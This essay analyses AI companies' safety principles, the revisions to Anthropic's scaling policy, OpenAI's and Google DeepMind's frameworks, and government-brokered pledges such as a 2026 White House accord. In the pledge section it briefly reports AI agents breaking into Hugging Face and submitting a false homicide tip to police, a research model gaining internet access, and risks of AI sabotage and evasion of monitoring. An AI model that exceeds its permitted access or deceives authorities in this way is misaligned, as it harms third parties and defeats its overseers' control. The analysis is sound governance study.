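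Orr and Davis call the case "a neat and tidy anomaly" because ethical decisions are rarely so straightforward and corporations are rarely so responsive. Google's employees had changed the company's policy, but its executives could still reverse it, and in February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles.

Moral responsibility is more useful when it comes with authority, such as the right to delay a launch, or protection for an employee who takes a concern outside the company. If a company makes an engineer responsible without providing the means to intervene, the main effect is to give it someone to blame. John Lazar of the Royal Academy of Engineering made a related point about the Dumfries House Principles. In remarks carried by IT-Online, he included in responsible practice "ensuring we are equipped to intervene when things go wrong".

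### Ethics washing

A less charitable explanation of companies' AI principles is ethics washing, done either to look good or to delay legislation. A related practice is ethics shopping, in which a company picks whichever of the many available principles suit its existing plans. Ruster takes these terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who discussed them in 2019.

Unlike ethics washing, responsibilization doesn't require bad faith. A minister and AI executives may sincerely believe that AI companies are best placed to make AI safe, and engineers may work hard to do it, but this would still be responsibilization. A company might also publish insincere principles that no official had asked for or used, which would be ethics washing without responsibilization. Both could occur together if a government sincerely assigned a duty to a company that only pretended to accept it.

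The gap between principles and practice, which critics often cite as proof of ethics washing, can arise because a cynical company never tried to carry out its principles or because a sincere one tried but its ethics team lacked the power to succeed. Better evidence would include private messages in which executives discuss why they want the principles, what happens when a principle first costs the company serious money, and whether the ethics team has a budget and can stop a product. Outsiders can rarely see any of this. They can more often see whether a company opposes a law that would require what it has already promised, so this is probably the most practical test.

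The Dumfries House Principles partly support the charge. They require very little of the companies, and they appeared just as law was becoming more likely, with the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, seeking a global agreement on AI and control of the American Congress about to change. Khaleej Times reports that Hassabis told the reception he valued the initiative because "it looks beyond regulation". He meant that it raises deeper questions about values, but a company that wanted to draw attention away from regulation could use the same words.

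However, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the participating companies, had just asked for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He traces the risks of AI to the choices of the people who build it and of "the societies that govern it", and proposes principles for American legislation. These include mandatory testing and a regulator that can ban the release of a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also argues that only law can ensure that companies generally comply. A company using principles to hold off regulation would not normally say this.

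It might, if it expected to shape the law or thought that the burden would fall harder on its rivals. Supporting legislation in general also commits a company to less than supporting a particular bill. A clearer test may come in November 2027, when Burnham wants world leaders to ratify an AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester. The companies have put their names to a text that says some red lines need international agreement. If one of them then lobbied against such an agreement, it would find the charge of ethics washing much harder to answer.

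Principles can also fail when everybody means well. In 2026 Floridi argued that they have multiplied until they lose force, a problem known as normative inflation. When there are hundreds of sets of principles instead of two or three, a company can nearly always find one it satisfies, few people remember which ones it endorsed, and breaking one is less likely to make news. The King hopes that the Dumfries House text might become a "Machina Carta", according to ABP Live's *Britain’s King Charles celebrates new set of ‘Humane Principles for AI’*. It would join the Terra Carta and the Astra Carta, two earlier sets of principles he has encouraged for private companies.

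Publishing more principles doesn't always weaken them. If 84 documents all call for human oversight, a company will find it harder to claim that nobody expects it. The damage comes mainly from lists that use the same word in different senses, or that are too general for any conduct to clearly violate. Some of the Dumfries House text is better. "Technical power confers no right to govern" is a definite political claim that a company could breach.

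### From European guidelines to binding law

Defenders of AI ethics principles can point to one case in which principles became law. The European Commission's expert group listed seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines, including human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to these guidelines and turns versions of those four requirements into legal duties for the makers of AI systems it classes as high-risk.

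This history also shows that ethics washing can be hard to recognise. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called its guidelines ethics washing in 2019. He complained that the group had softened its proposed red lines, which included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He may well have been right about how that happened, but five years later the Act banned social scoring anyway. His complaint about autonomous weapons still stands, because the Act excluded military AI.

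The European case shows that legislators can use principles as a rough draft for legislation. They adopted the parts they could turn into checks, such as whether a person can override a system. For others, such as environmental wellbeing, the Act relies largely on voluntary codes of conduct. A vague principle may therefore stay voluntary even after a law passes, because nobody has worked out how to tell whether a company has broken it.

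It is weaker evidence about lists that companies write for themselves. The expert group worked for the Commission, which can propose European laws and later did so. A principle in a company's own document can become law only if a legislator takes it up.

The Dumfries House Principles fall somewhere between the two. A British monarch can invite executives to a palace but cannot make rules for them. The prime minister can at least propose rules, and he and the head of his AI taskforce were at the reception, according to LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*. If Burnham's officials borrow from the text for the Manchester agreement, the red lines are the most promising part, since investigators could look for evidence that a company had built a self-replicating AI. It would be much harder to show that a company had not been prudent enough at the frontier.

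## Companies' own safety policies for their most capable models

In a frontier safety policy, a company decides beforehand which findings call for which safeguards. Such a policy should help an engineer who finds a hazard a week before a launch more than her company's general principles, which rarely give her a way to stop the launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best one to study in detail, since the company has published nine versions since September 2023 and logs the changes.

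### The if-then design of 2023

Anthropic wrote the first version around conditional promises. It named a dangerous capability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, and promised to test its models for it. If a model had the capability, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

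Under such a policy, the head of product could no longer weigh the engineer's discovery against the launch date promised to customers. The launch would have to wait until someone built the safeguard.

In the post that introduced the third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as "an internal forcing function". It could also be described as Bentham's yoke of foresight, except that the company imposed it on itself. The policy seems to have worked at least once, when Anthropic developed classifiers to meet the third safety level, which it put into effect in May 2025. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons.

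Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar policies, but the second hope mostly failed because it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

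Anthropic's original policy also set a numerical margin of safety, a sixfold buffer meant to ensure that tests would give warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In its revision log, Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The second version of the policy dropped the number and replaced tests fixed in advance with a duty to make a convincing case that a model was still far from the threshold. A company that must make such a case is more like the factory owner in court than the fire insurer working from a table.

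Other revisions loosened particular rules. After finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, on the grounds that rushed tests are worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its third safety level, it stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. It said that the few employees who might be able to steal a model hardly affected the dangers the level addressed. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept them.

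### What Anthropic promises alone

Anthropic completely rewrote its safety policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this separation. The policy covers four hazards: familiar kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems with aims their makers did not intend, and AI that automates research.

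The split is clearest in the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, to two years of progress in one, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, which together is like having 9 times the computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a single year would need 81-fold growth to count as double speed, and 18-fold growth would fall far short.

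At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for signs of trouble. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of its models' behaviour, and regular public reports. Its recommendations for the industry are much harder to satisfy. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the developer's models would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive.

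Anthropic's list for itself consists mostly of work to do, while the list for the industry consists of results to demonstrate. The company expects to achieve the recommended results for familiar weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee them. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing the risks. It also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

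This complicates the premise that company documents make developers responsible for foreseeing and managing the hazard. Anthropic still accepts a duty to foresee almost everything on the list, but it accepts a duty to manage only what it thinks one company can. It leaves the rest to the industry and whoever might govern it.

The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. One goal was to find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders who look for them for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 1, 2027, and reported completing it on October 6. The company says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

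Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

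Outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they can publish their disagreements. The trust can ask for a review at other times. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows these documents closely, notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for one for the August 2026 report, although Anthropic invited a review of part of it.

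Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match them, and delay until it does. It will also make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

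None of these promises requires a company to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is probably the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then. Since version 3.1 of its policy (April 2026), it has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's policy also uses capability thresholds, and the company has had similar trouble applying them. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* describes the July 2025 release of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out long tasks on a computer. ChatGPT Agent got four out of ten questions right on a hard biology test, while an earlier model got 1.5. OpenAI's threshold was the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but applied the safeguards for that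 level as a precaution. The week before, Elon Musk's company xAI had released its model Grok 4 without any safety information.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review is sensible because a model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. Anthropic recommends much the same kind of argument to the industry, but OpenAI has adopted it as its own practice.

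Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, names "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests with a lower alert threshold, so that the company has time to respond before a model reaches a critical level. The idea resembles Anthropic's abandoned buffer and has the same weakness, because someone still has to judge how far the alert threshold is from the critical level.

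### Measurement and judgement

These policies combine several of the techniques that O'Malley distinguishes. The table classifies the main devices by what they rest on.

| Device | What it mainly rests on | What records could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks | Measurement | The jailbreaks that outsiders found |
| Threshold for a doubling of AI progress | Measured growth, then expert judgement about its cause and future | Past test scores, but only for the growth |
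| Thresholds for biological weapons | Tests and expert judgement, with precaution when these are unclear | Test results, but no record of attacks |
| "Low" rating for misaligned AI | Scenarios and a chain of expert judgements | Known cases of misbehaviour |
| Security against thieves and insiders | Scenarios about who might attack | Past break-ins, mostly by weaker attackers |
| OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT Agent | Precaution | Very little |
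| Anthropic's promises about competitors | Judgement about other companies | Whatever those companies disclose |

None of them is based on how often the catastrophe has occurred, because it never has. Some of the other numbers can still be useful without such records.

The most careful measurement comes from METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the test scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An insurer would recognise METR's method of collecting many comparable observations, estimating a rate and stating the margin of error.

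But this is a rate of progress, and nobody knows how much more likely a disaster becomes when that rate doubles. The fire insurer got its figure of 0.004 by counting fires. To get a similar figure from METR's work, someone would have to guess how faster research affects the chance of catastrophe, and the result would depend far more on that guess than on the confidence interval.

Even the cause of the speed-up is partly a matter of judgement. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess, which is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this figure, and METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details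 were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be right, but the redactions mean that only a few people can check the figure.

Anthropic's decisions about the threshold show that measurements do little to settle whether it has been met. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the research is heading.

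The November decision is a good example of reasonable foresight because Anthropic acted on what it expected, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. Outside review is required for models the company judges to have crossed it, so it is less clear whether expecting future models to do so makes review compulsory now.

Mowshowitz is blunter about these decisions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he writes that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then settles the marginal cases on "vibes". He thinks most of the decisions are good, but he disputes the one about the newest model. He also wants Anthropic to say what test result would have changed its mind about biological weapons. This seems fair, because a judgement is easier to trust if the people making it have said in advance what would prove them wrong, which was the main attraction of the 2023 design.

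### Whether risk reports make the hazard calculable

Anthropic's log describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the August 2026 *Risk Report* states its main claims in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". The company considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

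Readers can turn these words into very different numbers. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%. If every misaligned model that got past the safeguards caused a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.005 × 0.3, or 0.15%. Another reader takes the same words to mean 4% and 55%, and gets 0.04 × 0.45, or 1.8%, twelve times as high. Society should want the $30 billion safeguard in the earlier example whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.3%. The first reader would therefore leave the safeguard out and the second would buy it, even though they agree with every sentence in the report.

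Printing the percentages would help because readers would at least know that they disagreed with the company or with each other. But it wouldn't make the hazard calculable, just as the three experts in the earlier example didn't make terrorism calculable for their insurer.

The reports are still useful as arguments that others can challenge. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favourable about the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the early warning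 threshold. Five days after this review came out, Anthropic itself decided that it had met the threshold.

Risk Reports can also reveal failures. A blog post on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it had previously missed. It also says that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that the best tests of automated research had become so easy that they no longer told models apart. If companies pooled records of failed safeguards, these might become the closest equivalent to an insurer's tables, although they would not show how often a failure leads to disaster.

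In 2004 O'Malley asked who gains and who loses from a technique, and the same questions apply to Anthropic's process. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, and outside reviewers may see it too, but everyone else gets the redacted version. Nearly everyone who might die in an epidemic therefore has no part in judging the risk.

The safeguards can also set one group against another, though less harshly than actuarial justice does. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a wider margin of safety against cyberattacks while it worked on reducing false positives, harmless requests that its classifiers block. A security specialist who can't get help with ordinary defensive work bears part of the burden of protecting everyone else. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its biological classifiers, but this does little for equally careful researchers it doesn't recognise.

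The policies do better on O'Malley's question about polarising risk and uncertainty, because the people who apply them can use a lot of judgement as well as the numbers. They may have too much discretion if the company can accept almost any test result by reinterpreting the threshold.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic gives three reasons for the February rewrite: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened the public case for action; the US political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness; and the requirements at the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to meet. It cites a study in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies.

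In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the most careless developers would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which might leave the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

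Critics saw this as a broken promise. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, most obviously because a rival is pressing ahead. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to accept that harm. Employees may have joined the company, and officials may have trusted it, partly because of the promise.

Anthropic replies that it always expected to revise the policy. It could have kept the wording of the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so weakly that it would never have to pause, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It prefers to make promises it can keep and say publicly where they fall short of what safety requires. The second version of the policy also already contained an exception to the earlier promise. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, provided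 that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the American government to regulate.

This argument defends the new policy well, but it is a weaker defence of how the company changed it. Normally, someone who discovers that a contract is impossible to perform has to renegotiate it with the other side. Anthropic made its promise to the public, which had no way to refuse the new terms. Bentham thought that people need law to protect their expectations, and a voluntary policy creates expectations without that protection.

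Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic slowed down anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents such steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The delay is evidence that the company's concern is real, but an employee who thinks a later model needs the same delay can't cite it as a rule.

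### A collective action problem

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but anyone who does so alone loses. Suppose two AI companies can each pause or race, and each gets an invented score that reflects both its profits and its concern about disaster. If both race, each scores 10. If both pause, each scores 12, because the reduced danger outweighs the lost sales. If only one pauses, it scores 3 and its rival scores 14.

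Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, scoring 14 rather than 12 if its rival pauses and 10 rather than 3 if its rival races. So both race and score 10, though both would score 12 if they both paused. If a regulator imposes a fine worth 8 points on any company that races, a company that races scores only 6 against a rival that pauses and 2 against one that races. Pausing still scores 12 and 3, so both pause. Both companies should therefore welcome a fine on their own racing, because each would score 12 instead of 10.

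The example also explains why Anthropic ties some promises to its competitors. If a company credibly promises to pause whenever its rival does, and to race otherwise, the rival can no longer get 14. It gets 12 by pausing and 10 by racing, so it should pause. But this works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply. More disclosure and outside review would therefore help with both the race and accountability.

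Other companies have made similar reservations. The 2025 version of OpenAI's policy allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote that same year that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. Factors peculiar to Anthropic can't easily explain why three rivals made this kind of reservation, which is roughly what we would expect from the game.

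Still, a company seems able to adopt inexpensive safeguards alone, and to accept delays that are short compared with its lead. Anthropic put the third safety level into effect on its own, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

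This would also explain a difference that Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor, but Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone. A company that saw the duty as purely its own would have less reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Would they welcome a binding rule?

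The two explanations differ most clearly on regulation. The companies Shamir describes used their own good conduct as an argument against it, while the two companies in the example would want to be regulated.

On this point, Anthropic fits the collective action explanation better. Amodei had asked for mandatory testing as early as June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's warning that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

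But Axios expected Amodei's proposals to prompt accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company has to wait 90 days, the leader may well stay ahead. A better test would be whether Anthropic backs a rule that burdens it more than its rivals, such as a stricter duty for whichever company has the most capable model.

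Amodei's support for law also has limits that fit the collective action explanation. According to an interpretation published in Lawfare, one of his essays reserves government intervention for market failures, including problems that companies cannot solve separately. On this view, a government should make the rules companies need to restrain one another and leave the rest to them. This is close to what governmentality scholars mean by liberal government.

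The two explanations can therefore both be partly right. A government that declines to bind every company leaves each company with a duty that the company can only partly fulfill. If officials deliberately choose not to bind the companies and encourage them to police themselves, responsibilization may explain why the companies have this duty, while the collective action problem explains why they keep retreating from their promises. But a government can also fail to act because its legislators disagree or are slow, and in that case it hasn't assigned the duty to anyone.

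Anthropic's response to a law binding all the leading developers would help show why it dropped its promise to pause. If the company then restored the promise, competition would look like the real reason. If it kept the weaker policy even though its rivals could no longer race ahead, the critics who saw a broken promise would have a much better case.

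## Pledges that governments broker

A company can write a safety policy without official encouragement, but when it signs a pledge at a government's invitation, officials have at least chosen whom to invite and have often helped write the text. These pledges are therefore the best test of the second premise, that public authorities govern by assigning responsibility.

### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed a summer of AI incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. On September 28, according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026), OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. The next day President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives and signed the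 accord with six of them: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also attended, but Microsoft did not sign.

The accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. It makes each company responsible for ensuring the safety of its own technology through four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The news agency ANI reports that the controls should cover models in training and in use, with particular attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats. It adds that the committee, which must be independent, hears from the others and, like the internal team, must make sure problems get fixed.

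If a model in training starts probing a supplier's network, the company's monitoring software should detect it. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, and if the team has been careless, the auditor should tell the board committee. This design is sensible because each layer can catch a failure in the one before it. But the company picks the auditor, the auditor reports to the company's directors, and nobody promised to tell the supplier, the public or the government.

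The signatories also set no deadline, named no auditor and provided no penalty for a company that skips a layer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, points out that the signatories only suggest companies "should" adopt the four layers, although they add at the end of the accord that they are committed to doing so. The first layer requires "robust" controls, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports the accord, asks which agency or document would determine whether they are robust.

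People at the lunch described a rather different agreement. Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade each other's homework, and Trump said they would be policing each other. Under the text, the companies meet regularly to update their standards but do not inspect one another. Sanger (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to have outside experts work alongside their developers and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. ANI's account of the text mentions only the auditor or evaluator, though OpenAI has since said it is committed to embedding external assessors.

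### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". A public promise creates a moral obligation, and governments have often relied on honour and shame, as Rose describes in his work on ethopolitics. But Trump could have asked Congress for something stronger. When a president calls a promise morally binding, he also tells the companies that he does not intend to make it legally binding, at least for now.

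He also said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). One possible reason is their own survival, since a company whose model caused a disaster could lose its customers, its investors and perhaps everything it owns. That reasoning would be prudentialist, and some signatories came close to it. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to assure customers that the technology works as intended. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that "safety is how trust is earned".

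Moral and prudential reasons only sometimes lead to the same decision. A company that wants to survive will pay for safeguards that protect itself. Because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth, it needs a moral reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly protects strangers, like the $30 billion one in the earlier example. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks neither reason is enough. He says competition is driving developers to make unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people", and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

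Basu also reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The company evidently thought investors would still want the shares after reading the warning. They might consider such a disaster very unlikely, or they might expect other people to suffer most of the harm. If so, concern for the share price will not make the company as careful as the public would like.

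### What officials asked for and what they checked

It is fairly clear that some people close to the president saw the accord as a transfer of responsibility. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar until early 2026, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility for the safe development of their products" and that this was far better than waiting years for an international agreement. He adds in CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* that the arrangement does not require new legislation from Congress.

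The government also had a realistic alternative, which it had used before. Under President Biden, AI developers had to share safety test results with the federal government. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, and his administration cancelled the requirement. Twenty months later, he signed an accord in which the companies check themselves. The accord meets the narrower definition of responsibilization proposed earlier, which requires an authority that assigned the duty and could have done something else.

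However, the administration may have been following the companies more than steering them. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had already committed to using independent evaluators. Eastland reports that the industry had pushed hard for outside assessors, while Trump's officials distrusted them, partly because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. The companies therefore seem to have persuaded the government on outside evaluation, which is probably the most useful part of the accord.

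The follow-up has been patchy. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. He has since appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to a "Super Intelligence Force", but he said its purpose was to keep the United States dominant in AI. When reporters asked how the administration would monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly.

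The White House was much firmer after an actual failure. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House said it expected full transparency from Anthropic, and that notification and remediation were "not optional". The accord requires companies to fix problems but not to notify anyone, so officials were holding Anthropic to a wider duty than it had agreed to. This response is better evidence for the second premise than the signing ceremony is.

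Officials can also use threats. The Cato Institute points out that the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which amounted to a ban from the market, and asks whether companies that break the accord could face the same treatment. It worries that the executive can impose sanctions with little need to justify them. The resulting uncertainty may be useful to the government. A company that can't tell what will provoke the president has a reason to be careful, as did the factory owner with the new coating, who had to guess what a court would expect. But the company may take more care to avoid provoking the president than to make its models safe.

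The second premise therefore holds only weakly for the 2026 accord. Officials assigned the duty and sometimes act as though it is binding, but they have done much less to guide the companies than the British Home Office did to guide car manufacturers and shops.

### Four pledges compared

The accord is one of a series. In July 2023, the Biden White House secured eight commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In May 2024, at a summit of governments in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including xAI, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States,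 China, Google and Meta did not.

| Pledge | Who asked | What the companies promised | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | The Biden administration | To test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect models from theft and report publicly, among other things | No penalty, and nobody had the job of monitoring |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments at the AI summit | To manage severe risks under published safety frameworks, with more accountability and transparency | No penalty, but outsiders can see whether a framework exists |
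| White House, September 2026 | The Trump administration | Four layers of controls and audits | No announced penalty, but possibly action by the FTC or the president |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | France's president, Emmanuel Macron | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Probably only criticism, since there are no deadlines or common risk limits |

The Seoul pledge is the best support for the second premise, because governments asked for a particular document by a particular date and mostly received it. Companies promised to publish their frameworks in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks at that summit, and Google DeepMind updated its existing one.

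Anthropic, though, had published its policy eight months before Seoul, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also started theirs without the pledge. So governments seem to have had more influence on other companies, which they got to copy a practice that these three had invented.

### Scoring the promises of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of compliance with any of these pledges. The researchers split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. For example, they turned the commitment on protecting models from theft into three questions: whether a company keeps its model weights secure, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them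 has the model.

With 16 companies, this meant 480 decisions. Two researchers made each decision independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. A company received a point only if its public documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged about 45%.

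Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. They also find that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. These two findings are about nearly the same companies, because all six members signed in July 2023. The only other early signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. Early signing therefore probably matters less than being a large frontier developer with staff to write reports and a good deal of public attention.

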